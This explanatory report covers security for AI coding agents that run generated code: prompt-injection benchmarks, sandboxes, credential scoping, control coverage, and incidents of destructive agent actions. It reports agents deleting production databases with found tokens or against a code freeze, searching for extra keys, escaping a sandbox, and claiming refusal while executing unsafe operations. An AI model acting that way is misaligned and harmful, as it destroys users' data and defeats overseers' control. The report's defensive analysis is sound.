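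The alternative is to let the script run and check each call as the script makes it. FORGE does this by wrapping the functions that agent frameworks use to run tools and the functions that two common Python libraries use to send web requests. A request from inside a script then goes through the same check as a direct tool call, after the script has computed the request's arguments.

When the check rejects a call, part of the script has already run. If the script is deleting a list of databases and `shop` is fifth, four are already gone by then. The script may stop with the job half done, or catch the error and go on to the sixth. Inspecting the script before it runs prevents the first four deletions too, but only if the inspection finds the problem.

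Rules that depend on earlier actions can also miss actions inside a script. If a script reads a secret file with Python's built-in `open` function and then posts the contents to a website, FORGE intercepts the post but has no record of the read unless a developer has also wrapped `open`. Without that record, the rule against sending secrets would not detect the secret. Some actions, such as traffic over a raw network connection, never reach the check, so a sandbox must restrict them.

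A developer can combine the strengths of both approaches by changing the tool. If the only way to delete anything is a function `delete_databases` that takes the complete list of names and can be called only once per task, the script has to compute the whole list before it deletes anything. The check then runs on all seven names, including `shop`, while every database still exists.

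## Attack tests on agents that run generated code

When an agent runs a model's output directly, anyone who can influence the text the model reads may also influence the code that runs. That code has the agent's privileges, which can include access to the user's files, passwords and network connections.

### From an untrusted document to an executed call

Suppose a developer asks an agent to tidy up a project, and the agent opens a file that a stranger contributed. The harness adds the file's text to the model's context, next to the developer's request. The model receives both as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in that sequence reliably separates information from instructions. If a passage in the file presents deleting the customer database as part of the clean-up, the model may write `delete_database(name="shop")`, which the harness then runs like any other call.

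The call parses, the database exists, and the server may be in a suitable state for the deletion. Only authorisation is missing. A grounding layer with a fixed list of actions wouldn't detect this either, but it would limit the attacker to those actions. An attacker could at worst have made SayCan misuse its kitchen skills, whereas an agent with a shell can run any program its account can access.

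*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) measured how often this route works. The researchers put a poisoned file of coding rules into a project, gave the assistant an ordinary programming task, and recorded the commands it ran. They tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot with 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 314 attack texts, success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. A rules file is a good place for an attack because assistants are meant to follow it.

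The attacker is sometimes the user. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide for companies and public authorities, describes a website that solves mathematical problems by having a model write a program, which the server then runs. A visitor can word a problem so that the model writes harmful code. Comparing the code with the visitor's request would not catch this attack, since the code does what the visitor wanted, so the website needs a rule about what visitors may do.

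### RedCode and the model's own refusal

Without a check on authorisation, much depends on whether the model refuses harmful actions. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *RedCode* with 25 risky scenarios, such as deleting system files, installing an untrusted package and running code with a security bug. They prepared 30 Python programs per scenario, 750 in all, and Bash versions of 600. Each program also came as a short summary and as a detailed description in English, giving (750 + 600) × 3 = 4,050 test cases.

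The agents worked in Docker containers, a common kind of sandbox, and a script classified each result. It recorded a rejection if the agent's reply or output contained a refusal, and an attack success if the harmful effect occurred, which it could determine by checking whether a file in the container had been deleted. Everything else counted as an execution failure, such as when the agent tried to delete the file but couldn't.

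Guo and colleagues tested 19 agents, built on three frameworks with models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The agents rarely refused, and attacks often succeeded. They refused operations that would damage the operating system or its files more often than operations that only ran insecure code. They were more likely to act on a description in English than on the equivalent code, and more likely to run Bash than Python. Safety instructions in the prompt helped somewhat, but many attacks still succeeded.

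Agents built on the OpenCodeInterpreter framework did better than the others, which Guo and colleagues attribute to restrictions written into the framework's code. When these restrictions blocked a command, the permission error could count as a rejection, so some of the apparent caution came from a pre-execution check rather than from the model.

A separate part of RedCode contains 160 requests to write malicious software. Guo and colleagues gave them to nine models, first alone and then as agents that could test and revise their code. The table shows five of the nine.

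| Model | Requests refused by the model alone | Requests refused by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 98.9% | 96.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.5% | 30.6% |
| GPT-4o | 19.4% | 18.1% |
| GPT-4 | 13.8% | 11.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.1% | 0.0% |

All nine models refused less often as agents, though for some the difference was small. Refusal rates varied much more between models. A developer who relies on refusal can lose almost all of this protection just by switching models.

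These models are several generations old. RedCode also does not test prompt injection. The user in its tests openly asks for the risky action, so an agent that complies is sometimes doing what an authorised person wants. Injected text usually conflicts with the user's task, which gives the model an additional clue that the action is unwanted.

Counting refusals can also misrepresent what an agent did. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026) embedded unsafe operations in routine software tests and checked the sandbox for evidence that they had run. Agents refused 44.36% of requests in code, but the sandbox showed that the unsafe operation had run in 73.61% of cases. If both rates cover the same runs, agents refused and carried out the operation anyway in at least 18% of them. RedCode's scripts check for words of refusal before they check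 for damage, so they would count such a run as a rejection.

### Newer models and hidden instructions

*RedCodeAgent* (2025) automated the search for requests that agents will carry out, and again found that attacks often succeeded and agents rejected few requests. But research on agents that execute code remained scarce. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025. Only three (3.5%) were about such agents, while 56 (66%) dealt with attacks on the model's input. They suspect that convenience explains much of the difference, since anyone with access to a model can test attacks on its input, but testing code execution requires a complete agent with tools.

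The count probably understates the research somewhat. Hossain and colleagues classify an attack by where it begins, so they may count an injection that ends in executed code as an attack on the input. Their list of benchmarks also omits RedCode. Most tests of current coding agents appeared in 2026, after the period Hossain and colleagues covered.

*SABER* (2026) tests agents in software projects whose files and settings change as the agents work. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of harmful outcomes, at 54.7% of runs, compared with 63.9% for GPT-5.4 and 84.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Justified refusals before the harm began were rare. Of the harmful runs, 47.7% involved a misunderstood task, 25.4% an injected instruction and 25.1% compliance with a harmful request. Training a model to refuse malicious requests would do little to reduce the largest group, because in those runs the model did not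 detect that its actions were wrong.

Attackers can also use bug reports, since coding agents often treat them as tasks. Vaughan (2026) describes IssueTrojanBench, a benchmark by Singh, Yang and Chen that hides harmful steps in bug reports. In 4,176 runs with Cursor, Claude Code and Codex, 66.5% of the malicious reports got past every safeguard. The model's refusal was the main defence, and the harness contributed less.

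Four other studies found lower rates. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) used a standard set of prompt injections. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) poisoned a project's configuration file and asked the agent to set up the project. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) collected 43 real attacks from GitHub and replayed them with simulated tools. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) tested whether misleading messages could make an agent take unauthorised actions while recovering from an interrupted operation.

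| Study | Agent or model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| *AutoRedClaw* | Codex with GPT-5.4 | 23.3% |
| *AutoRedClaw* | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7% |
| *Beyond the Payload* | Codex with GPT-5.4 | 31.0% |
| *Beyond the Payload* | OpenCode with GPT-5.4 | 17.1% |
| *Beyond the Payload* | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 25.0% |
| *Beyond the Payload* | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6% |
| *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* | A small, fast model | about 20% |
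| *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* | Four other current models | attacks failed |
| *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* | Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 0 of 288 |

The studies used different attacks, so their success rates cannot be ranked. Comparisons within *Beyond the Payload* are more reliable. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded more often in Codex than in OpenCode, which suggests that the harness matters as well as the model. The user's wording may also matter. Attacks on GPT-5.4 in Codex succeeded 37.5% of the time when the request was vague and full of typing errors, compared with 17.5% when it was terse. The vague requests had the higher rate in all four agents, but each rate is based on only about 40 runs.

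An agent can also have a low attack rate because it gets little done. In *AutoRedClaw*, Claude Code completed 36.7% of its tasks under attack and Codex 70.0%. In the replay of GitHub attacks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave no answer in 16 of 43 runs and Opus 5.5 gave none in 22. An agent that stops answering is safe from the attack, but anyone who can post a comment can then interrupt its work. The small model's failures matter in practice because developers tend to choose fast, cheap models for agents that process every new bug report.

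Some attacks contain no instruction that a model could recognise and refuse. *SINGED* (2026) offered agents several programs advertised as having the same function. One was a counterfeit that returned the correct result but also did something forbidden, so a user who looked only at the result would have had no reason to suspect it. Seven model releases never ran the counterfeit when they could choose among three sources. When the researchers removed the harmless alternatives, the same releases ran it in 55 of 175 test combinations.

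### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

The lowest published attack success rates for commercial coding agents come from a test by the firm Trajectory Labs of the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on July 17, 2026. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, commissioned the test and published the results in its product announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Trajectory Labs wrote 72 prompt-injection scenarios, did not show them to Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaked data, fraud or stolen passwords.

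| Agent | Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Full access | 19.03% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Automatic review of actions | 5.83% |
| Newest Claude models in Claude Code | Permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| Newest Claude models in Claude Code | Automated check of actions | 0% |

With 720 attempts per model and setting, the Codex rates correspond to 137 and 42 successful attacks, so automatic review stopped about two thirds of the attacks that had worked with full access. The Claude models tested with the automated check were Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. If the average of 0.09% covers the same three, it corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts. Because the models themselves resisted nearly all of these attacks, the check had almost nothing left to stop, and its perfect score is little evidence of how well it works.

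Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not among those reported. This might have made the newer Claude models look worse, since attacks that work on one Claude model might carry over to its successors, or better, since Anthropic may have trained the successors to resist the weaknesses of Opus 4.7. Nobody tuned attacks on the models in the table, whereas a real attacker can keep trying until something works on the model in use.

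The comparison with Codex was also out of date when it appeared. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic reviewer the week before, which could change the results. Both agents also used a browser interface built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the protections in the two companies' own browser extensions. Many of the harms in the test do not require running generated code, so the rates are only indirect evidence about attacks through a shell.

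Zero successes in 720 attempts does not rule out a low success rate. If all attempts were independent, the true rate could be as high as 0.4% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). But ten runs of the same scenario resemble each other, and if each scenario counts only once, the upper end is about 4%. Both figures apply only to attacks of the kind Trajectory Labs wrote.

Later that summer, an outside researcher, Johann Rehberger, found a different kind of attack. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that he got harmful code to run in Claude Code with the automated check switched on, and that he puts the success rate at 80%. That rate is for one attack he developed for the purpose, so it doesn't contradict the average over 72 scenarios, but it does mean that users can't take the zero as a guarantee.

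### Frameworks that ran the model's output

Many early agent frameworks passed the model's output to an interpreter on the same machine, without isolating it. *Agent Audit* (2026) lists two 2023 examples from LangChain, a popular framework. Both were components that solved problems by calculation, and both let arbitrary code run through `exec`, the Python function that Code as Policies also used. An audit described in *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) found 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks, 12 of which let an attacker run code remotely. The auditors also tested 51 applications and found 17 vulnerable, 16 of them to remote code execution.

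The problem was still common two years later. In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a program that writes requests in plain language and adjusts them until one reaches a sensitive function, such as one that runs code or queries a database. They tested it on 20 widely used open-source agents and found 34 previously unknown, exploitable vulnerabilities in 14 of them. They reported all 34 to the developers, and 23 have since received an identifier in the public catalogue of security flaws, which makes them easier to track but does not mean they have been fixed.

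Direct execution accounts for only part of the known flaws in agent software. *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications* (Shen, Dai and colleagues, 2025) classified 221 vulnerabilities in 50 applications. Code injection was the most common type, with 48 cases and an average severity of 9.24 out of 10. But 95 of the 221 arose in the user interface, often from mistakes that also occur in ordinary web software. Another count found that 52 (24%) arose because the application passed the model's output to a tool without adequate filtering. These are the cases a check between model and tool could have addressed.

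Shen and colleagues also classify how developers respond to such flaws. Some add a warning or move the risky code into an experimental package, which leaves the flaw in place for anyone who still uses that code. Others filter the output, rewrite the code or remove the feature. Isolating the code keeps the feature and limits the damage, as long as whoever installs the application configures the isolation correctly.

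Some developers ignore a report or dispute that it describes a real vulnerability, and Shen and colleagues put them in a separate category. A coding agent is meant to run commands, and the shell runs a command prompted by a stranger's file the same way it runs one the user wanted.

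## Sandboxes and permissions as limits on what code can do

A developer can limit the harm an agent's code does even if neither the model nor a check reliably recognises a harmful action. Before the agent starts, the developer decides which files, hosts and databases its code can reach, and then lets the code do anything within those limits. The limits hold whether the model misread the request, an attacker planted an instruction, or a shell altered the command on its way to the program. They also work on scripts whose arguments aren't known until the scripts run. But they don't block mistakes that involve only the files, hosts and databases the code is allowed to reach.

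### Running only part of a language

Code as Policies, a 2022 robot system, rejected programs that contained a few dangerous constructs and ran everything else. *STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026), developed at the bank Capital One, allows only code within a permitted subset of Python. It parses each program into a tree of statements and expressions and compares the tree with that subset. A developer sets the subset for each use, including the packages, built-in functions and tools a program may call and how deeply its loops may nest.

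STELP then translates the program into a version that does the same work under extra controls, and executes it one statement at a time. Each tool call gets a time limit and automatic retries, and runs in a separate proxy service. If STELP stops the program, another language model generates an explanation of the reason for the model that wrote the program.

To test how well STELP blocks unsafe code, the researchers had a model insert security flaws into 164 safe solutions to programming exercises, which produced 470 unsafe programs after human review. STELP blocked all 470 and ran 98.1% of the safe ones. CodeShield, a tool from Meta that searches code for known dangerous patterns, blocked 68% of the unsafe programs and allowed 93% of the safe ones. On a separate set of 361 programs, STELP always produced the correct output. It added a median of 0.19 milliseconds to the running time, with a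 mean of 4.93 milliseconds and a maximum of 520.

These results are better evidence about a narrow job than about a general agent. Shinde and colleagues wrote the permissions to cover the minimum that the 164 safe programs needed, then tuned them slightly. Most of the unsafe programs called a function or imported a package outside those permissions, so STELP would have stopped them even if the call had been harmless. The researchers also picked the 361 programs because they were compatible with the same settings. An agent that needs a new package every day would run into far more false blocks. The unsafe set is also a little easier than it looks, since it includes programs that write past the end of a list, which ordinary Python already stops with an error.

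STELP catches some violations only when it reaches the offending line. In one of the paper's examples, a script searches Wikipedia, adds a record to a database and then tries to open a network socket. STELP blocks the socket, but the earlier calls have already run.

To serve the user who wants to "remove the old test database", a developer would have to add `delete_database` to the list of permitted tools. STELP can reject invalid arguments, but `test_2026` is a valid one.

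### Containers, system-call filters and virtual machines

An agent with a shell can start programs in any language, so a restricted version of Python does not contain it. Limits on such an agent have to come from the operating system or a layer beneath it.

A container gives a group of processes its own view of the files, the other processes and the network. Code that erases everything it can find erases only the container's contents and any host folder the user has made writable inside it. All containers on a machine share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to files and devices, so a flaw in the kernel can let code escape the container. Careless settings have a similar effect, and an industry survey cited in *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) found that 76% of Docker containers run with elevated privileges.

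Programs use system calls to the kernel to open files, make connections and start new processes, and a system-call filter rejects chosen kinds of call. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) describes one network setting of Codex in which a filter on Linux intercepts the calls that open connections or send data, so that all traffic has to go through a supervised proxy. The filter works the same way for every programming language, but it has little information about the purpose of a call. For example, a query that lists the databases on a server and a command that deletes one both reach the kernel as data sent over a connection.

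Some systems reduce a program's contact with the host's kernel. For example, gVisor intercepts a program's system calls and handles most of them itself. A virtual machine goes further by running its own complete kernel, so code that exploits a flaw in that kernel still has to escape the virtual machine to reach the host. Lightweight virtual machines such as Firecracker simulate very little hardware so that they start quickly. Anthropic describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest isolation option for Claude Code. Even strong isolation can fail, and OpenAI reported in 2026 that its agents had escaped from a sandbox.

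All of these mechanisms protect the machine that runs the code. The three databases are on a different server, which receives the same deletion request whether the code runs on a developer's laptop or in a sealed virtual machine.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

If network limits block the sandbox's connection to the database server, no code inside the sandbox can delete a database. This is the simplest protection available for tasks that don't involve the databases.

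Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs to limit access to both files and the network. Without network limits, an agent under an attacker's control could leak the user's private keys. Without file limits, it could change the system's configuration to give itself network access.

Most products let the user list permitted hosts, and they send all traffic through a proxy that checks each destination against the list. A single broad entry can weaken this protection. Anybody can open an account on github.com, for example, so an agent allowed to reach that site can upload stolen data to an attacker's account. By default, Claude Code's proxy relies on the host name that the program supplies and does not inspect encrypted traffic, so code in the sandbox may be able to name a permitted host and reach a different one. OpenAI's Codex documentation, *Agent approvals & security*, warns that a host name's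 address can change after the check. Codex blocks names that resolve to private addresses, which reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

The agent can delete the old test database only if its server is on the list of allowed hosts. A filter that checks only host names then lets the agent delete any database on that server. A developer could have the proxy read each request and reject those that delete `test_2026`, but this is another pre-execution check, and someone has to write the rule.

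### Testing whether an environment is closed

A sandbox combines many settings, and one mistake can leave it open without any visible sign. Rabin and colleagues therefore wrote 51 Python tests that try what malicious code might do, such as reading system information, changing files, contacting outside servers or gaining administrator rights.

The researchers ran the tests on Dyff, a platform for evaluating AI systems. Dyff ran the untrusted code in gVisor containers without administrator rights, limited its use of resources, and blocked all outgoing traffic except to a few internal addresses. The code could not contact any outside server, gain administrator rights or shut the system down. On a research laptop, the code could contact the outside by every route tested and could shut the system down.

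The tests also revealed that on Dyff, the container's environment variables, which are settings that any program inside it can read, included keys and internal addresses. Code could do little with them while the network was closed, but if the container had been allowed to contact a key's service, the code could have used the key there. Rabin and colleagues reviewed whether the container needed these variables.

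A good result on SandboxEval means that the settings work as intended, but it does not prove that nothing can escape. To avoid damage, the researchers replaced many dangerous operations with harmless ones, such as checking whether the code had permission to change a file instead of changing it. None of the 51 tests attacks a flaw in the kernel or in gVisor.

### A valid key inside the sandbox

The database server decides what to allow based on the account behind a request. An agent presents a credential, such as a password or an access key, to prove which account it is using. Under the principle of least privilege, a developer gives each program only the rights that its task requires. The table assumes a sandbox that is perfectly sealed except for a connection to the server.

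| Rights of the key in the sandbox | `test_2024` | `test_2026` | `shop` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the server | can be deleted | can be deleted | can be deleted |
| Databases whose names begin with `test_` | can be deleted | can be deleted | safe |
| `test_2024` only, for one hour | can be deleted | safe | safe |
| Reading only | safe | safe | safe |

The sandbox is the same in all four rows, and only the key determines which data the agent can destroy. Isolation and authorisation are separate problems. An agent in a sealed virtual machine can still delete every database if it has an administrator's key. With a read-only key it can delete none of them, even when it runs on an unprotected laptop, though it could erase the laptop's files.

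The key for `test_2024` requires no judgement about the user's request at the time of the call, because whoever issued it had already decided that "old" meant the database from 2024. If a service automatically issues a key for whatever database the agent names, the ambiguity returns. The narrow key also doesn't control when the agent acts, so the agent can still delete `test_2024` halfway through its final backup.

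An expiry time limits how long a stolen or forgotten key works. It gives little protection during the task, since deleting a database may take only seconds.

A developer may also give an agent a key with narrow permissions but leave broader keys where the agent can find them. The agent's effective permissions then include those of every key it can find and use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit an authentication error and, without asking the user, searched environment variables and configuration files for other keys.

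One remedy is to keep keys outside the sandbox. Claude Code can give commands a placeholder instead of the real key. A proxy outside the sandbox then inserts the real key, but only into requests to hosts the user has approved for that key. Code inside the sandbox can't copy the key and use it elsewhere, but it can still make requests with the key's full rights. If those rights include deleting `test_2026`, the mistaken deletion succeeds.

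Anthropic's cloud sessions keep the user's GitHub token outside the sandbox and issue separate credentials inside it that allow only repository access. The cloud version of Codex makes secrets available while it installs the required software, then removes them before the agent starts. The agent can't misuse the secrets, but it also can't do any work that needs them.

### Which actions a control can reach

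A rule in the `delete_database` function stops only agents that call the function. If an agent has a shell and a key to the server, it can write a script that connects to the server and deletes the database without calling `delete_database`. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes from a model's decision to its effect. They include a request to a remote tool server, a command the harness starts, a connection that a script opens itself, a background process that continues after the call has returned, and a job handed to a scheduler.

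The researchers compiled the list with help from two language models, so it may be incomplete. They then worked out which routes a control would check from each of several positions.

| Position of the control | Routes it checks, out of 15 | Information it has |
|---|---|---|
| A gateway between the harness and remote tool servers | 1 | the content of each request |
| A gateway that local tool servers also go through | 3 | the content of each request |
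| The harness's own permission rules | 5 | tool name, arguments and session |
| The kernel | 13 | file paths and network addresses, but not the tool or session |

The counts leave out routes whose coverage depends on the installation. A control in the kernel can check almost every route but has the least information about what the agent is doing. Five routes, including background processes and scheduled jobs, get past every control above the kernel, and adding a gateway to the harness's rules does not block them.

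Most of the table is based on reasoning about designs. To test it, Toyoda and colleagues replayed 15 fixed actions through a real harness, with no language model involved, and compared each control's records with those of a separate sensor in the kernel. The actions covered only four of the 15 routes. The harness's rules and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which opened network connections, started processes, wrote files and read credentials, took effect without a check.

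ActPlane, the kernel-level product in the test, checked seven of the 15 actions, far fewer than its position would allow. It missed all seven tool calls and one network message of a type it does not monitor. The setup with the harness and gateway had mostly different gaps, so together the two setups checked 14 of the 15 actions. For this reason, the researchers recommend combining controls from different layers.

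In this study, a check means only that an action went through a control. The control might still have made the wrong decision, and the researchers did not measure how often that happens. They measured blocking in one setup, where a network barrier stopped both direct connections that the gateway would otherwise have missed. The barrier refuses all direct traffic, so it needs no information about what the agent is trying to do.

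### How current products isolate code

The makers of coding agents combine several of these mechanisms, but their defaults differ. Codex turns on its local sandbox by default. Commands can change files only in the project and temporary folders, and have no network access. The folder that holds the project's version history is read-only, so the agent can't easily destroy earlier versions of the code. The agent has to ask for approval to go beyond these limits. Codex uses macOS's built-in Seatbelt sandbox on Macs, bubblewrap (which gives a command a restricted view of the files) and system-call filters on Linux, and its own sandbox on Windows.

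Codex also always requires approval for calls to outside tools that are labelled destructive, because a local sandbox can't contain what those tools do. This rule would cover a correctly labelled `delete_database`, but not one whose author left out the label. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company keeps a list of expected network destinations for its own use of Codex and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

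Claude Code has a similar sandbox for shell commands, also with Seatbelt or bubblewrap, but users have to switch it on. Commands can then write to the project folder and a temporary folder, and can contact only hosts that the user or an automated check has approved. By default, they can read almost every file on the computer, including files with credentials, because Anthropic leaves it to users to list the files they want to protect. The sandbox also blocks changes to Claude Code's own settings files, since a command that could edit them could give itself more permissions.

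This sandbox does not cover the agent's built-in file tools, local tool servers or a few other helper programs. To limit all of them, a developer has to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox program that Anthropic provides. Anthropic tells users to always do this when they turn off permission prompts. The container protects only what is outside it. OpenAI similarly warns that when Codex has full access inside a container, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's own credentials.

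By default, Claude Code lets commands run outside the sandbox in two cases so that the agent can keep working. If a required component is missing, commands run without the sandbox. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside, which requires approval in some modes but not in others. Users can turn off both behaviours, but the agent then can't finish some tasks.

Cloudflare, which runs websites and programs on a worldwide network, isolates generated code with something lighter than a container. Its *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* argues that containers are too slow and expensive if every user of a popular service has an agent, since each container takes hundreds of milliseconds to start and hundreds of megabytes of memory. Cloudflare's Dynamic Workers instead run code in isolates, which are separate compartments within the program that executes JavaScript. Isolates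 start much faster and need much less memory. They have to withstand attacks on the JavaScript engine itself, so Cloudflare adds a second sandbox around them, according to *Cloudflare Says Containers Are Too Slow for AI Agent Sandboxing*.

In this design, the model writes a program that calls functions the developer has supplied. The runtime passes each call out of the sandbox to the real service. Cloudflare's *Dynamic Workers, now in open beta* (2026) includes an example in which a single setting blocks all other outgoing traffic, so the code can affect the outside world only through the supplied functions. A developer could supply one function that lists databases and another that deletes only `test_2024`, and keep the server's key outside the sandbox.

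This brings back the fixed list of action primitives, although the model can still combine them freely with loops and conditions. The boundary prevents the code from doing anything outside that list but, unlike the grounding layers of 2022, doesn't choose or reword the model's action. It also prevents the code from bypassing the `delete_database` function, as it could with a shell.

### What isolation costs

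Someone has to write those functions and decide which rights each one carries. For Dynamic Workers, developers also have to bundle any outside packages with the code. A container or virtual machine is better for an agent that needs a full Linux system with a shell, and Cloudflare also sells containers for that purpose.

For coding agents, the main drawback of sandboxing is that some tools stop working. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs its own configuration. Docker does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and on macOS neither does version control over SSH, a common way to log in to other machines. Windows users have to run Claude Code inside a Linux environment to use the sandbox. Codex's sandbox may fail inside a container that blocks functions the sandbox needs. OpenAI advises turning off the sandbox in that case and relying on the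 container's limits.

Users can exempt a tool that fails in a sandbox, but the exemption can allow more than it appears to. If a user lets a script in the project folder run outside Claude Code's sandbox, the agent can edit the script from inside the sandbox and then run it with the user's full access. The same applies to Docker Compose, which starts containers from a file that the agent may be able to change.

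The database example has this problem. Most database drivers ignore the proxy that Claude Code uses for network traffic, so they can't connect from inside the sandbox even if the user has approved the server. Anthropic's solution is to run the script that needs the database outside the sandbox, with a permission prompt before each run. The script can then access everything the user can.

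## Reported incidents of destructive agent actions

Coding agents have deleted databases and files that their users needed, and some of those users have published accounts. In the best documented case, on 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. The company's founder and its hosting provider have both described the incident publicly, and they agree on the command that caused it.

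### PocketOS

The agent was the one built into the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, it was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it came across credentials that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting provider. It needed an API token, a type of access key, to do so, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that he didn't know it could also delete volumes.

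The agent sent Railway a single request with the token, the operation `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. Railway's server carried it out without requiring confirmation, and nine seconds later the production data was gone. The backups stored with the volume were lost too, and the newest one Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

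Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the command and explains that it took effect at once because it went through the API. A volume deleted in Railway's dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. The request had only made the backups look unavailable.

On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data" back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) calls the recovery apparently complete. Techzine reports that data from the past few months could not be fully recovered, but this matches what Crane described in the first post, before Railway found the data. Crane did not say in the announcement whether anything was still missing, so the main evidence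 for a full recovery is Railway's own account.

Press accounts also differ on the agent's task and the key it found. The Zambian Observer's *AI Coding Agent Wipes Startup’s Production Database in 9 Seconds* says the agent was assigned to fix the mismatched credentials, which would make the deletion a bad way of doing the task rather than an action outside it. In Crane's account, the agent came across the mismatch while doing something else. NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026) describes the task as routine infrastructure optimisation. Smith's *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) says the agent found a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, but Crane and Abdelwahab both describe a Railway token, and they are more likely to be right because their accounts are first-hand.

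The deletion request was well-formed, and the volume existed. The main problem was that the request was unauthorised, because nobody had asked for a deletion. It was also not applicable, because live services were using the volume.

A token without rights over production would have prevented the deletion. Crane claims that Railway offered none and that every token had full rights. Abdelwahab replies that tokens can cover an account, a workspace, a project or a single environment, and that this one covered the whole account because Railway's setup process made the broadest choice the easiest. But he describes no stored token limited by type of operation. If Crane needed the token to manage the live service's domains, even a token limited to a single environment might have been able to delete the production volume.

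Someone reading a permission prompt could have noticed that the task did not require deleting anything. The prompt would not have shown that the volume held production data, because the request contained only a string of letters and digits. Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, such as one sent by text message.

Railway instead made the mistake reversible. A week later, it announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that volumes deleted through the API now also remain recoverable for 48 hours. Abdelwahab also recommends connecting agents through Railway's MCP server because it offers only a predefined set of tools. But an agent with a shell and a token on disk can bypass those tools, as this one did, so the 48-hour delay is more dependable.

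### Replit

In an earlier case, from July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software conference SaaStr, was developing a product with the online programming platform Replit's agent. According to @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, a code freeze was in force and Lemkin had told the agent eleven times, in ordinary language, to change nothing. The agent still wiped the production database, destroying more than 1,200 records. It had reportedly concluded that recreating the tables was the cleanest fix.

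This account retells the incident more than a year later, and its least certain part is the agent's reasoning. If the freeze and the instructions were as described, the action was plainly unauthorised. Repeating an instruction only adds text to the model's context, and the database server never receives that text. Lemkin or Replit could have enforced the freeze by removing the agent's permission to change the production database, or by giving it a separate development database.

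### A production database in the wrong argument

In July 2026, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to a personal website's database and let it run commands and fix problems on its own. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells the developer's Reddit post. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. Prisma, a tool for managing that structure, does some of this work in a "shadow" database, which it empties first. The agent supplied the production database as the shadow.

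Prisma then emptied the database and began rebuilding it from an outdated set of instructions. The reset affected all 22 tables, and two of them disappeared because the old instructions didn't include them. Users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools were lost. The developer restored much of the content from backups and other sources. That post is the only source for this account, including the explanation of the cause.

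The database existed and Prisma accepted the command, but the command was not applicable, because emptying a shadow database makes sense only if nobody needs its contents. A filter for words such as "delete" or "drop" would probably have let the command through. Antipov recommends asking for confirmation before any `prisma migrate` command, which would have caught the mistake if the developer knew what the shadow option does. Using a database account without permission to remove tables would have prevented the loss even if nobody understood the command.

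### Forty-eight thousand files behind 614 links

The September 2026 case involved a script that the agent had written itself. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer asked Claude Code to make eleven repairs to software for analysing stock options, and told it to work on copies and leave the original files alone. Ten repairs went well. The eleventh required rebuilding a test copy of the project, which meant first clearing out the old one.

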